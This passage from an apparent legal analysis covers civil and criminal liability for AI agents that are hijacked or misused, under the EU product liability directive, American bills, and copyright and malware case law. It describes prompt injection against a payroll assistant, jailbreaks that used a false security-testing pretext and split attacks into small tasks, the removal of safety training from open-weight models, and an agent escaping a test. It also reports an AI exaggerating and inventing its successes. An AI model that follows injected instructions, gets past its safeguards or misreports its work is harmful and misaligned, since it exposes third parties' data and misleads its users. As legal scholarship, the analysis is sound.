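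Sharkey argues that developers should not escape liability just because another business completes the product. She relies on *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), in which the US Supreme Court held, under maritime law, that manufacturers of equipment such as turbines could have a duty to warn about asbestos parts that others added later. But the duty arises only if the manufacturer has no reason to believe that users will realise the danger, and the payroll developer had told its customer about the danger.

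Proving a defect may not be enough for most of the payroll victims, because they have lost only money and American product liability law mainly compensates injuries to people and damage to property. The same limit defeats many negligence claims.

### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 product liability law and settles several of these questions. It covers products that businesses first supply or use in the EU from 9 December 2026, while products already on the market stay under the old law. The original wording was "after 9 December 2026", which would have left products launched on that day outside both laws. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected this in May.

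A directive takes effect through national legislation, which the member states had to bring into force by the same date. If a state is late, a victim there generally can't enforce the directive against a private company. The victim would have to rely on existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can, or sue the state for the delay.

Software is a product under the directive, whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud. The developer of an AI system is a manufacturer, and so is a business that develops a product for its own use. The payroll company would therefore probably count as the assistant's manufacturer, which would avoid the gap that exists in American law, and the developer would count as the manufacturer of a component. A component's manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the defect came from the design of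 the larger product, and the developer would point to the missing approval step to show this.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or the public at large is entitled to expect. This avoids the problem in the fertilizer case, because the 40,000 people belong to the public even though they bought nothing. Courts must consider relevant cybersecurity requirements, and a security vulnerability can itself make a product defective. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The existence of a better product does not by itself prove a defect, so the competition results would be only part of the evidence.

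Manufacturers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. It doesn't cover defects they know about but can't fix, so it won't help with prompt injection, which everyone in the industry knows about. A developer could still argue that the public isn't entitled to expect a model more resistant to prompt injection than anyone knows how to build. The directive doesn't resolve that argument, which will matter most to developers whose models are already among the most resistant.

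A manufacturer isn't normally liable for a defect that arises after it releases a product, but it loses this protection if the defect is a lack of safety updates within its control. Developers control hosted models for as long as they run them. The attack on Grok still worked two months after xAI learned of it, and this rule could apply to that sort of lapse if it caused a loss that the directive covers. The directive doesn't create a separate duty to issue updates, and a manufacturer isn't liable for an update that the product's owner neglected to install.

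The rules on proof also favour claimants. The court must presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. An assistant that posts a payroll database to a stranger fits the last description well. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect is likely and does not have to explain how the AI system works. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

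The attacker's crime makes little difference to the manufacturer's liability. Under Article 13, a court may not reduce that liability because a third party's act also contributed to the damage. The directive gives the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. The payroll company therefore could not reduce its liability by blaming a thief nobody can find.

### What the payroll victims could recover in Europe

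Even with this help, most of the 40,000 would recover nothing under the directive. It covers death, personal injury, damage to property that people don't use exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use professionally. The attacker copied the records without destroying them, and the directive expressly distinguishes destroyed data from leaked data. Privacy infringements and purely financial losses don't qualify on their own either.

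A few victims might have a claim. Someone who became mentally ill after the leak, not just ordinarily worried, could recover treatment costs and lost income if a doctor certified the illness and the court accepted that the leak caused it.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, is more useful to the others. It gives people a right to compensation from organisations that mishandle their data, and the directive leaves that right intact. In *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), which arose from the hacking of Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a person's fear that their data will be misused can count as damage. It also held that the agency had to prove its security was appropriate, and that it could not escape liability merely because outsiders had committed the attack. The payroll company and its clients are more obvious defendants in such a claim than the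 developer, since they decide how to handle the records.

Only individuals, not businesses, can claim under the directive. The clinic in the jailbreak case therefore could not recover its costs, though a patient injured when the clinic's systems failed might have a claim. The owner of the booking system in the loose-instruction case could not recover its costs either.

The directive's exemption for free and open-source software also matters in the stripped-model case. It covers software that the developer supplies outside any commercial activity, as a non-profit organisation usually would. The directive does apply if the developer charges for the software or collects users' personal data for most purposes other than improving it. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a company that gives away an open-weight model to attract customers to its paid services. The directive treats free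 supply in the course of business as commercial, so the company can't rely solely on charging nothing for the model. If another business builds an exempt model into a commercial product, that business is liable for the model's defects. Because the extortionist removed the model's refusals, there is also the question of who is liable for a product after someone has substantially modified it.

### Two American bills

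Two proposals would bring American law closer to these rules. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill from Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would classify AI systems as products nationwide. PolicySoup lists the bill as still in committee. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a model bill for state legislatures called the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*.

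The Senate bill would do more for the payroll victims' losses. Its definition of harm includes financial and reputational injury, so the $250 each victim lost would count, and the victims could sue as a class. To prove a design defect, they would still have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, unless the design was manifestly unreasonable. The bill would also let a court infer a defect from the kind of incident that defects ordinarily cause. It doesn't mention prompt injection.

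Its treatment of deployers is odd. If the developer is in court and able to pay, the judge would have to dismiss a deployer that had neither substantially modified the system nor intentionally misused it. A payroll company that bought a ready-made assistant and carelessly gave it access to everything could be dismissed from the federal case. The company in the running example probably could not, because the bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who designs or codes an AI system for their own commercial use. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* summary, state law would still apply except where it conflicts with the bill, so the victims might still be able to sue a careless deployer for negligence in state court.

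The bill refers to harm to businesses, but it gives the right to sue only to individuals, classes of individuals and government lawyers, so companies such as the clinic could not sue under it themselves. Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026 contains similar rules on defects and deployers, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

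The institute's bill is more specific about what makes a model defective. A court would have to consider whether the model's safeguards were "reasonably robust" against jailbreaks, prompt injection and the removal of safety training. It would also consider whether a person could have stopped the harmful act, for example by approving each action, and whether that control was practical to use. A model that matched the state of the art could still be found defective if it fell short of the practices listed in the bill, so a developer couldn't defend itself merely by showing that its competitors' models were just as vulnerable.

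But the bill leaves it to each state's existing law which kinds of loss victims can recover, so the payroll victims could prove a defect and still lose their case because they had lost only money. The bill also covers only models that could cause serious harm, such as killing people or disrupting critical infrastructure, if they ran without meaningful human control. It would not cover a small model incapable of such harm, even though an attacker could use that model to empty a payroll database. Combining the institute's standard for defects with the Senate bill's definition of harm would serve these victims better than either bill alone.

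### The dispute over using product law at all

In *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024), Sharkey argues that judges have repeatedly extended product liability to make the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply pay for it. She also values lawsuits for the information they produce. Clinical trials miss some of a drug's dangers, and suits by injured patients can reveal them and give the manufacturer a reason to keep looking. She expects lawsuits to do the same for AI until regulators know enough to write good rules. On this view, a developer can't test a model once before release and then ignore what happens to its customers.

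Ramakrishnan worries that liability also gives developers a reason not to test for dangers. A test that reveals a danger can later become a claimant's best evidence, and he thinks strict liability makes this problem worse. Less testing would matter for prompt injection because deployers depend on developers' own published test results when they set an agent's permissions. The institute's bill would weaken the incentive to avoid testing by making the adequacy of testing a factor in whether a product is defective and letting courts draw adverse inferences from missing records.

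His main objection is the gap in coverage, which helps explain why he prefers negligence. Product liability applies only to products that somebody has sold or distributed, and OpenAI had not sold anyone the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Courts could extend the law to models that developers release free and without any commercial motive. But everyone in a product's chain of distribution can be liable, so a hobbyist who puts a downloaded model into a free app might then be liable too. Part of this objection is specific to American law. The European directive already covers products that a business makes for its own use, although Hugging Face could not claim under it because it is a company.

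In a product claim, the court also looks at the finished design, when the failure may lie in how people ran the system. Suppose the developer's staff in the jailbreak case had received an alert about the user and ignored it. The model would be no more defective than before, but the developer would have been careless. A jury can consider both defect and negligence claims, but the weaker one may undermine the other. In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a California appeals court held that a jury could not find that a car's design was free of defects and also find that the company had designed it negligently.

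Finally, Ramakrishnan thinks that law built around consumers will undervalue everyone else. Car companies have often put their passengers' safety ahead of pedestrians', and AI developers have a similar reason to favour the people who pay them. The payroll company wanted an assistant that would deal with email unattended, but the 40,000 people bore most of the risk. The European test avoids much of this criticism because it is based on what the public may expect, but the criticism still applies to American courts that ask what the buyer expected.

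Ramakrishnan and Sharkey disagree less than this suggests. Ramakrishnan is open to strict product liability for some egregious malfunctions, as long as it supplements negligence. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) now argue that negligence should govern some kinds of AI harm and product liability others. Sharkey's own principle points to such a division in the payroll case. The developer was the party that could most cheaply have given the model a safer default, but only the payroll company knew that its assistant could open 40,000 people's records.

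## Users who remove safeguards and the suppliers behind them

In the jailbreak and stripped-model cases, the agent did what its user wanted, whereas the payroll company never wanted its assistant to send out the records. Hardly anyone doubts that these users are liable. People disagree about what claim victims still have against the developer when the user has no money or can't be found.

### What the user owes

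A person commits an intentional tort if he intends a harmful result or knows it is substantially certain to follow. The jailbreaker meant the model to get into the clinic's systems, so the clinic could sue him for trespass to chattels, the tort of interfering with someone's movable property. But California's Supreme Court held in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) that unwanted electronic messages amount to this tort only if they damage a computer system or impair its functioning, and an intruder who only looks around may do neither.

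The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking statute, is more useful to the clinic. It lets the victim of a break-in sue the intruder for the cost of investigating it and repairing the damage, usually once losses reach $5,000 in a year. The same provision does not allow suits over negligently designed software, so the clinic could not use it to sue the developer for making the model too easy to fool.

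The extortionist's victims can recover the money they paid him, and damages for severe distress if his threats were outrageous enough. A jury could also award punitive damages against either man.

Recklessness covers users who don't aim to cause harm but don't care whether it happens. Suppose the man with the stripped model had told it only to raise money from a list of strangers by whatever means worked. He would be reckless if he knew that it might resort to threats, could easily have prevented this and went ahead anyway. He would struggle to deny that he knew, because he had deleted the model's refusals. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, would go further and make it a crime for users to knowingly bypass an AI system's guardrails.

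The distinction between intentional and reckless harm affects whether victims collect any money. A debt for wilful and malicious injury survives the debtor's bankruptcy, but the US Supreme Court held in *Kawaauhau v. Geiger* (1998) that a debt for reckless injury does not. Ordinary liability insurance, however, excludes harm that the policyholder intended, so a victim's lawyer may prefer to call a borderline act reckless in the hope that an insurer will pay.

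The jailbreaker has also broken his contract with the developer, whose terms of use will almost certainly forbid hacking. The developer can close his account and sue him, but the clinic can't sue under the contract because it is not a party to it. The extortionist may not have broken any contract. Some open-weight licences prohibit illegal uses, but the popular MIT and Apache 2.0 licences don't restrict how people use the software.

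### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a real jailbreak on a much larger scale. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group it identified as Chinese state-sponsored using its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded.

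The group got past Claude's training by falsely claiming to work for legitimate security firms and telling Claude that it was taking part in defensive testing. They also built software that split each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking a password, that looked legitimate on their own. Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example of a database theft, it worked for two to six hours, while a person spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results and approving what to take. Claude also exaggerated its successes and sometimes invented them, so the group had to check what it reported.

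The humans picked the targets and approved the break-ins, which is enough for an intentional tort, however little of the other work they did. But they would be hard to sue, because foreign states are largely immune from suit in American courts. In *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017), a federal appeals court threw out a Maryland man's claim that Ethiopia had infected his computer with spyware, because part of the wrong had taken place abroad. A company that lost data to this group would soon consider suing Anthropic instead.

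Anthropic's account could help both sides in such a case. The individual requests looked innocent, and the group relied mostly on open-source tools that professional testers also use, so a reasonable monitor might have missed the campaign for a while. But at its peak the group sent thousands of requests, at a sustained rate of several operations per second, which no human tester could manage. A court would want to know how long this had gone on, but the report gives no starting date. After detecting the campaign, Anthropic spent ten days mapping it, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying affected organisations. It then improved its classifiers, though American rules of evidence stop claimants from using later improvements to prove earlier negligence.

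### Who answers for an altered model

Unlike the spies, who did not change Claude's parameters, the extortionist altered his copy of the model. This raises the question of whether the altered copy is still the developer's product.

Courts dealt with removed safeguards long before AI. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a young worker injured his hand. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the design, even if it could have foreseen the alteration. Many other states do hold manufacturers liable for alterations they could have foreseen. New York softened its rule in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), where a grocery had removed the guard from a meat grinder. The court accepted that the manufacturer might have had a duty to warn about using the machine without the guard. A warning would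 be useless in the stripped-model case, because the extortionist wants a model without safeguards.

Under the European Union's product liability directive, a modification is substantial if it meets the threshold in the relevant product safety rules. If those rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial when it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the existing hazard or increases the risk. Software changes count too, as DataGuidance notes. Someone who makes a substantial modification outside the manufacturer's control counts as a manufacturer only if they then supply the product or put it into service in the course of a commercial activity, so a lone criminal using their own modified copy may not qualify.

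Under the European Union's directive, a manufacturer keeps control of a modification if it authorises or consents to it. A victim could argue that the developer of an open-weight model consented, since open-weight licences commonly allow people to modify the model. Under the directive's recitals, a manufacturer doesn't consent to the addition of a component merely by making it technically possible or failing to prohibit it, and a court might take the same view of modifications. That reasoning is harder to apply when the licence expressly permits modification. A non-profit developer could use its licence to forbid users from removing refusals, but might then lose the directive's open-source exemption, which is for software that anyone is free to change.

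The AI LEAD Act, the Senate bill, would treat a deployer as a developer if he substantially modified a system or intentionally used it contrary to its intended use, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary. A deployer includes a person who uses a system for his own purposes, so both the jailbreaker and the extortionist would qualify. A court could hold both the deployer and the original developer liable for the whole loss if each had contributed to it. The bill also lets a victim sue the deployer in place of a developer that is insolvent or out of the court's reach. That would help against a business that had built its product on a foreign model, but not against an extortionist who has no money.

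The Future of Life Institute's model bill is the strictest on developers. An alteration to the model relieves the developer of liability only if the developer proves that it could not reasonably have foreseen the change and that the change was the proximate cause of the harm. A change doesn't count if the developer knew or should have known that releasing the model would make it possible. Ordinary prompting doesn't count either, so a jailbreak would not relieve the developer of liability. The bill treats any developer that released the model parameters used to cause the harm as a manufacturer.

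The European rule and the institute's can give opposite answers in the stripped-model case. Suppose the extortionist's agent wipes a victim's family photographs, a loss the European directive covers. Suppose the developer releases models commercially and its initial risk assessment never mentioned that users might remove the refusals. Under the European wording, the change was unforeseen and made the model more dangerous, so it was substantial. Unless its licence amounted to consent, the developer could then argue that the harmful model was somebody else's product and that the defect arose after release. Under the institute's bill, the developer should have known that people would remove the refusals, so the alteration is no excuse and the developer remains the manufacturer.

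If the developer had written the risk down, neither rule would treat the change as substantial. Read literally, the European definition therefore benefits a developer that leaves an obvious danger out of its assessment. A court could avoid this by asking what a competent assessment would have foreseen, or by finding that the model was defective from release because its refusals were so easy to remove. The institute's bill still requires the victim to prove a defect, although weak resistance to the removal of safety training counts towards one.

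### Answering for a customer's wrong

The victim may do better to sue over what the supplier knew about its customer than over the product itself. Negligent entrustment is the tort of supplying a thing to someone who the supplier knows, or has reason to know, is likely to use it dangerously. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), a shop sold a rifle to a man who was very drunk, and he shot his former girlfriend. Florida's Supreme Court held that a shop could be liable to someone injured as a result of such a sale.

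A developer that hosts its model supplies it again with every request, so what the developer later learns about a customer can count against it. If staff in the jailbreak case had seen an alert showing the user probing hospital networks and left his account open, they would be in much the same position as the clerk who sold the rifle. But courts developed this tort for physical objects and physical injuries. The clinic would have to persuade a judge to extend it to an online service, which would probably be easier if patients had come to harm.

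The developer in the stripped-model case knew nothing about the individual people it gave its model to, only that some of them would be criminals. K-Mart could have said that some of its customers were criminals too, but the case against it depended on what its clerk could see about one man.

Aiding and abetting is harder to prove, because the supplier must want the wrong to succeed and take an active step to help it. In the leading recent case, *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's claim that seven American gun manufacturers had knowingly supplied dealers who sold to drug cartels' traffickers. The Court held that selling to everyone on the same terms while failing to police the dealers showed at most indifference.

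The Court had taken the same approach in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). The family of a man killed in an attack on an Istanbul nightclub had sued social media companies whose platforms ISIS had used. According to *Supreme Court rules Twitter not liable for ISIS content* (2023), Justice Thomas wrote that merely creating such platforms is not culpable, even though groups like ISIS can use them for terrible ends.

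For contrast, the U.S. Supreme Court pointed to *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), in which it had upheld the conviction of a mail-order pharmacy. The pharmacy sold one small-town doctor at least 300 times as much morphine as a typical physician used. It gave him discounts on his biggest orders and pressed him to buy more, although the authorities had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were buying from it.

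Anthropic knows that hostile groups use its models. It published a misuse report in September 2026, which one malware catalogue indexes under dozens of group labels. Under the reasoning in *Twitter*, that general knowledge does not make the company an accomplice, and its account bans suggest that it wants to stop these groups. A host would come close to the pharmacy's position if its sales staff offered a bulk discount to an account that its security staff had already flagged for break-ins. An open-weight developer could hardly do anything similar by publishing one file for everybody.

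Victims could still win against suppliers in two ways despite these decisions. A failure to act can count as aiding if the defendant had an independent duty to act, so a statute requiring developers to watch for hacking could change the result. The decisions also don't protect a supplier from a claim that it was itself negligent. Mexico sued mostly for negligence, and had to argue aiding and abetting only because a 2005 statute shields gun makers from most suits over criminal misuse. Congress has not passed a similar statute for AI developers.

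### Copying machines, file sharing and Cox

Copyright owners have sued makers of copying technology for decades, and the results bear on what a developer owes after it has given up control. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) traces these cases. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that Sony was not liable for selling the Betamax video recorder, because the device was capable of substantial lawful use. Napster, a file-sharing service, lost in court in 2001. It ran a central index of its users' music files and could have blocked the infringing ones.

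Its successors, Grokster and StreamCast, distributed software that worked without a central index, so they could not control what people did with it. Open-weight developers are in roughly the same position, and it did not protect the two companies from liability. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court held that anyone who distributes a product with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright is liable, under a theory called inducement, for the infringement that follows. The companies had tried to attract Napster's former users, and their advertising revenue grew as people used the software more. They had also made no attempt to develop filters, though the Court added that this would not have been enough by itself to make them liable.

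If courts applied the same principle to hacking, a person who removed a model's refusals, republished it and advertised it for breaking into company networks would be civilly liable for his customers' break-ins, whether or not he was also guilty of a crime. The original developer would not be liable, as long as it had promoted the model for ordinary work. Terms of use that forbid hacking would help the developer show its intent, even if nobody could enforce them.

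In March 2026 the Supreme Court narrowed the copyright rule further in *Cox v. Sony*. Record companies had sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 163,000 notices of infringement by its subscribers in 2013 and 2014. Over those two years Cox cut off 32 subscribers for repeated infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. The Court ruled unanimously for Cox, and seven justices held that a service provider that knowingly keeps serving infringing customers is liable for their infringement only if it induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it.

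Under that rule, the developer in the jailbreak case would escape secondary liability even if the clinic had reported the user and been ignored. Ochoa thinks the majority went wrong by treating a service like a product. Sony had no further contact with Betamax buyers and could not tell which of them were infringing. Cox had a continuing relationship with its subscribers, and Ochoa thinks the Court should have addressed whether a provider must end that relationship once it learns what a particular customer is doing. The objection seems even stronger for a hosted AI model, because Cox only carried data, while the developer's own computers generate the plan for breaking into the clinic and issue the commands.

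*Cox* doesn't bind a court hearing the clinic's claim, because it interprets the Copyright Act and the majority was reluctant to add to what Congress had written. Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, who agreed only with the result, would have kept ordinary aiding-and-abetting liability in copyright law. They noted that a court can sometimes infer intent when a person acts knowing that harm is substantially certain. A developer that kept serving a user after watching him break into one clinic and start on the next might meet that test. Negligence is the easier claim, since the clinic would only have to show that a reasonable host would have closed the account.

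Under these rules, a host that can monitor its users may be liable for misuse it sees and ignores. A developer that publishes its model's parameters cannot see how people use the model and has no user accounts to close. Unless the developer advertises the model for crime, a victim can complain about little except the decision to release it.

### The dispute over open release

The case for holding the developer liable starts with how easily users can remove a model's safety training. Gade, Lermen and colleagues reported in *BadLlama* (2023) that they had done this to one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200 without damaging its general abilities. A developer that knows this can't honestly call refusals a precaution against determined criminals. It also can't recall copies of a model once it has published the parameters. If Anthropic had published Claude's parameters, it could not have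 banned the attackers in September 2025, and it probably wouldn't have known about their campaign.

Supporters of open release say that it benefits everyone. The European Union exempts non-commercial open-source software to avoid hampering research and innovation. A clinic can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company, and researchers can study the model directly. Ramakrishnan's argument about benefits to others is especially strong here, because a developer that gives its model away receives few of the benefits and could avoid liability by not publishing.

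Anthropic argued in its report that models that can be used for attacks should still be released, because the same abilities are crucial for stopping attacks. Its investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the evidence. The company has an obvious interest in this argument, but defenders do need capable models. The argument is weaker for open weights than for hosted access, because a host can serve defenders and still block attackers. The case for open weights is stronger where defenders can't use a hosted model, for example because its classifiers mistake their work for an attack.

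Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), argue that critics should measure marginal risk, meaning how much a released model adds to what criminals could already do. They found that most research at the time did not. Marginal risk matters in court because it affects causation. If several equally capable models were already available, the developer can say that the extortionist would have used one of the others. That is a fair defence for a latecomer but a poor one for the company that first made the ability widely available.

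The developer will also argue that it isn't responsible for what the extortionist freely chose to do. That defence is as weak here as it was for the payroll company, because the danger of misuse is what would make the release careless. The developer has a better chance of arguing that it owed no duty to strangers.

The most sensible way to judge the release is as if the model had never been trained to refuse requests, since anyone who wants to remove its refusals can. A jury would then decide whether a careful developer would have published that model, given its benefits and what else was available. OpenAI ran a similar test in 2025, before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and found that it still performed worse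 than o3, a model OpenAI already hosted. The Future of Life Institute's bill would require courts to consider whether a developer had tested for the removal of safeguards before publishing a model's parameters.

Developers may also be able to keep some dangerous knowledge out of a model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), filtered material relevant to biological weapons from a model's training data, and the model then withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on such material. A claimant could argue that filtering was a reasonable alternative design. That argument would be less convincing for hacking, which draws on much the same knowledge as ordinary programming.

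On this approach, the outcome in the stripped-model case depends on what the extortionist needed the model for. Almost any language model can write threatening emails, so a developer whose model did only that would have a good defence. But if he used the model to break into well-defended systems and steal his material, and no other freely available model could have done that, his victims would have a serious negligence claim against a developer that published the model without checking what it could do with its refusals removed.

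## Criminal liability and the malware precedents

A jury can make a developer pay damages for a careless release, but carelessness alone is rarely a crime. To convict someone of hacking, an American prosecutor usually has to prove what the defendant intended or knew. Courts have dealt with this requirement since around 1990 in cases against people who wrote computer viruses and hacking tools, and those cases are the best guide to how courts might treat people whose AI agents break into computers.

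### Four states of mind

The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code of 1962, which many states have drawn on, distinguishes four mental states. Suppose a man sends an AI agent into a rival firm's network and the firm's server crashes. He acted purposely if he wanted the crash, and knowingly if he wanted only the customer list but was practically certain that copying it would crash the server. He was reckless if he was aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk of a crash and went ahead anyway, and negligent if he should have noticed such a risk but didn't. Recklessness and negligence also require a gross departure from proper conduct, so the ordinary carelessness that supports a civil claim isn't enough.

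The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main federal hacking law, mostly requires intent. The Senate committee that considered it did not want to punish people who stumbled into someone else's files, so it said that breaking in had to be the person's conscious objective. Section 1030(a)(5) sets out three offences for damaging a computer.

- Intentional damage, in paragraph (A), means knowingly sending a program, code or command and thereby intentionally damaging a computer without authorisation. A first offence can bring ten years in prison.
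- Reckless damage, in paragraph (B), means intentionally getting into a computer without authorisation and recklessly damaging it. The maximum is five years.
- Causing damage and loss, in paragraph (C), also requires intentional unauthorised access, but the prosecutor need not prove any attitude to the damage. The maximum is one year.

The five- and ten-year maximums apply only if the harm is serious enough, for example if losses reach $5,000 in a year. Damage means impairing the integrity or availability of data or a system, so copying 40,000 records and leaving them intact probably doesn't count. Section 1030(a)(2) makes it a separate offence to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information.

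The Act therefore punishes reckless damage only when the person broke into the computer on purpose. Someone who recklessly lets an agent get into a stranger's computer has not committed any of these offences, because he intended neither the access nor the damage.

### The attacker behind the assistant

The attacker in the payroll case never logged in to the company's systems. He wrote an email, and the assistant opened the records and sent them to him. Courts dealt with a similar defence long before computers. In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted her baby dead gave a nurse a bottle of laudanum, an opium preparation, and told her it was medicine. The nurse thought the baby didn't need it and left it on a mantelpiece, where a five-year-old child found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder, even though she had meant the nurse to give it.

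Under this doctrine of innocent agency, someone who commits a crime through a person who is unwitting or too young to be guilty is the principal offender. The doctrine is needed because an accomplice is usually guilty only if somebody else committed the crime, and here nobody else did. Krook applies it to people whom AI agents hire through gig-work websites, and who may run an errand without knowing it is part of a crime. If an attacker hijacked an agent to steal a laptop and the agent paid an unsuspecting courier to collect it, the attacker would be guilty of the theft and the courier would not.

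The Model Penal Code's version of the doctrine mentions only innocent persons, and an AI agent is not a person. Federal law avoids this problem because it punishes as a principal anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a federal crime if he performed it himself. The statute doesn't require that a person perform the act. A prosecutor could also ignore the doctrine and treat the assistant as a tool, like a burglar's crowbar. Under either approach, the attacker is guilty of committing the crime himself.

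The attacker's lawyer would do better to argue about authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant took money to look up a licence plate in a database he had permission to use. The Supreme Court held that he had not violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because it doesn't punish people for misusing information they may lawfully obtain. The payroll assistant also had permission to open the records. But the attacker had none, and a company doesn't authorise an outsider by giving permissions to its own assistant.

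The Grok theft would be harder to prosecute this way, since the attacker wrote openly to bots that were meant to read public posts. Prosecutors might prefer to charge wire fraud, which covers schemes to obtain money or property by deception over electronic networks. The defence could then argue that there was no person to deceive. Britain's Fraud Act 2006 deals with that argument by covering false representations made to machines.

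The jailbreaker has no such arguments, because he wanted the model to break into the clinic. He is as guilty as if he had typed the commands. The same is true of the attacker in an incident that Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial security company, described to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. According to the Taiwanese report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), an AI model guided the attacker into a water utility's control network, and the attack involved more than 2,800 attempts on its login credentials.

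### What the malware cases decided

| Author and program | Offence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Morris, the Morris worm (1988) | Intentional unauthorised access that caused damage | Three years' probation, 400 hours' community service and a $10,050 fine |
| David Smith, Melissa (1999) | Intentional damage | 20 months in federal prison and a $5,000 fine |
| Onel de Guzman, ILOVEYOU (2000) | None that fitted | Philippine prosecutors dropped the charges |
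| Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman, Mirai (2016) | Conspiracy to violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Five years' probation and 2,500 hours' community service each, and $127,000 in restitution |
| Taylor Huddleston, NanoCore | Aiding and abetting computer intrusions | 33 months in prison |
| Marcus Hutchins, Kronos | Conspiracy, and helping to advertise an interception device | Time served and a year of supervised release |

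Morris was a graduate student who wanted to expose weak security on the early internet. His worm spread from one computer to another, checking whether each already had a copy. Morris worried that administrators would fake the sign of an existing copy, so he had the worm copy itself anyway one time in seven. That rate was far too high, and computers at universities and military sites stopped working. Morris argued that the government had to prove he intended the damage, but in *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court held that his intent to access the computers was enough. Congress has since rewritten the provision, but the same principle still applies to the one-year offence.

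Lawyers now look to the Morris case for guidance on AI agents because the worm spread without his direction once he had released it. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a client alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, uses the case to support a theory of liability for the summer's break-ins. The case shows that someone who builds a program to enter other people's computers can't escape liability because the program acts on its own. It is much weaker authority against a company whose agent escapes from a test, because Morris intended the intrusions and the company was trying to prevent them.

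Smith posted an infected document to an online discussion group, and the virus then emailed itself to 50 of each victim's contacts. When he pleaded guilty, he said he had expected only minor harm and had included features to prevent anything worse, but he accepted that the virus had caused more than $80 million in damage. Underestimating the harm did not protect him from conviction, and it wouldn't protect a jailbreaker who told an agent to delete one file from the clinic's server and then saw it wipe the whole network.

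De Guzman escaped punishment for ILOVEYOU, which infected millions of computers around the world in May 2000, because the Philippines had not yet made releasing a virus a crime. Investigators there tried to use a law on credit cards and other access devices, but it didn't cover his conduct. The legislature passed a law against hacking and viruses in June, too late to apply to him. Extradition to the United States was also impractical, because it normally requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries.

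The three men who wrote Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and similar devices and used them to flood websites with traffic. One of them, Jha, then published the program's source code on a hacking forum. According to his plea agreement, he wanted to be able to deny having written it if the police found it on his computer. Other people built their own versions, and an attack in October 2016 cut off access to Twitter, Netflix and other large sites. The three men's convictions were for what they did with their own network of devices, so the case doesn't settle whether publishing the code made them responsible for strangers' attacks. Their sentences were light because they had helped the FBI a great deal.

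Huddleston sold NanoCore, a $25 program that let buyers control other people's computers remotely, record what they typed and watch them through their webcams. Prosecutors did not accuse him of breaking into anyone's computer himself. He said at first that he had designed it for people such as school technicians with small budgets, and that he had disabled the copies of some customers who misused it. But he sold it on a forum popular with hackers, and he admitted in his plea that he had intended customers to use it maliciously.

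Hutchins is better known for stopping WannaCry, a worldwide ransomware outbreak, in May 2017. The FBI arrested him that August because he had earlier written Kronos, a program for stealing bank logins that a partner sold to criminals. The judge spared him prison because he had turned his life around, but the conviction stood.

Other developers of equally dangerous software have avoided prosecution. Metasploit, which the security researcher H. D. Moore first released in 2003, contains working attacks on known flaws, and both professional testers and criminals use it. Moore has not been charged over the criminals' attacks. He differs from Huddleston less in his code than in what he wanted other people to do with it. A jury can infer that intent from the program's features, advertising and customers, and from how the developer reacted on learning of a crime. Huddleston disabled a few customers'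 copies, but that wasn't enough to outweigh the other evidence that he intended criminal use.

### Offences of supplying a tool

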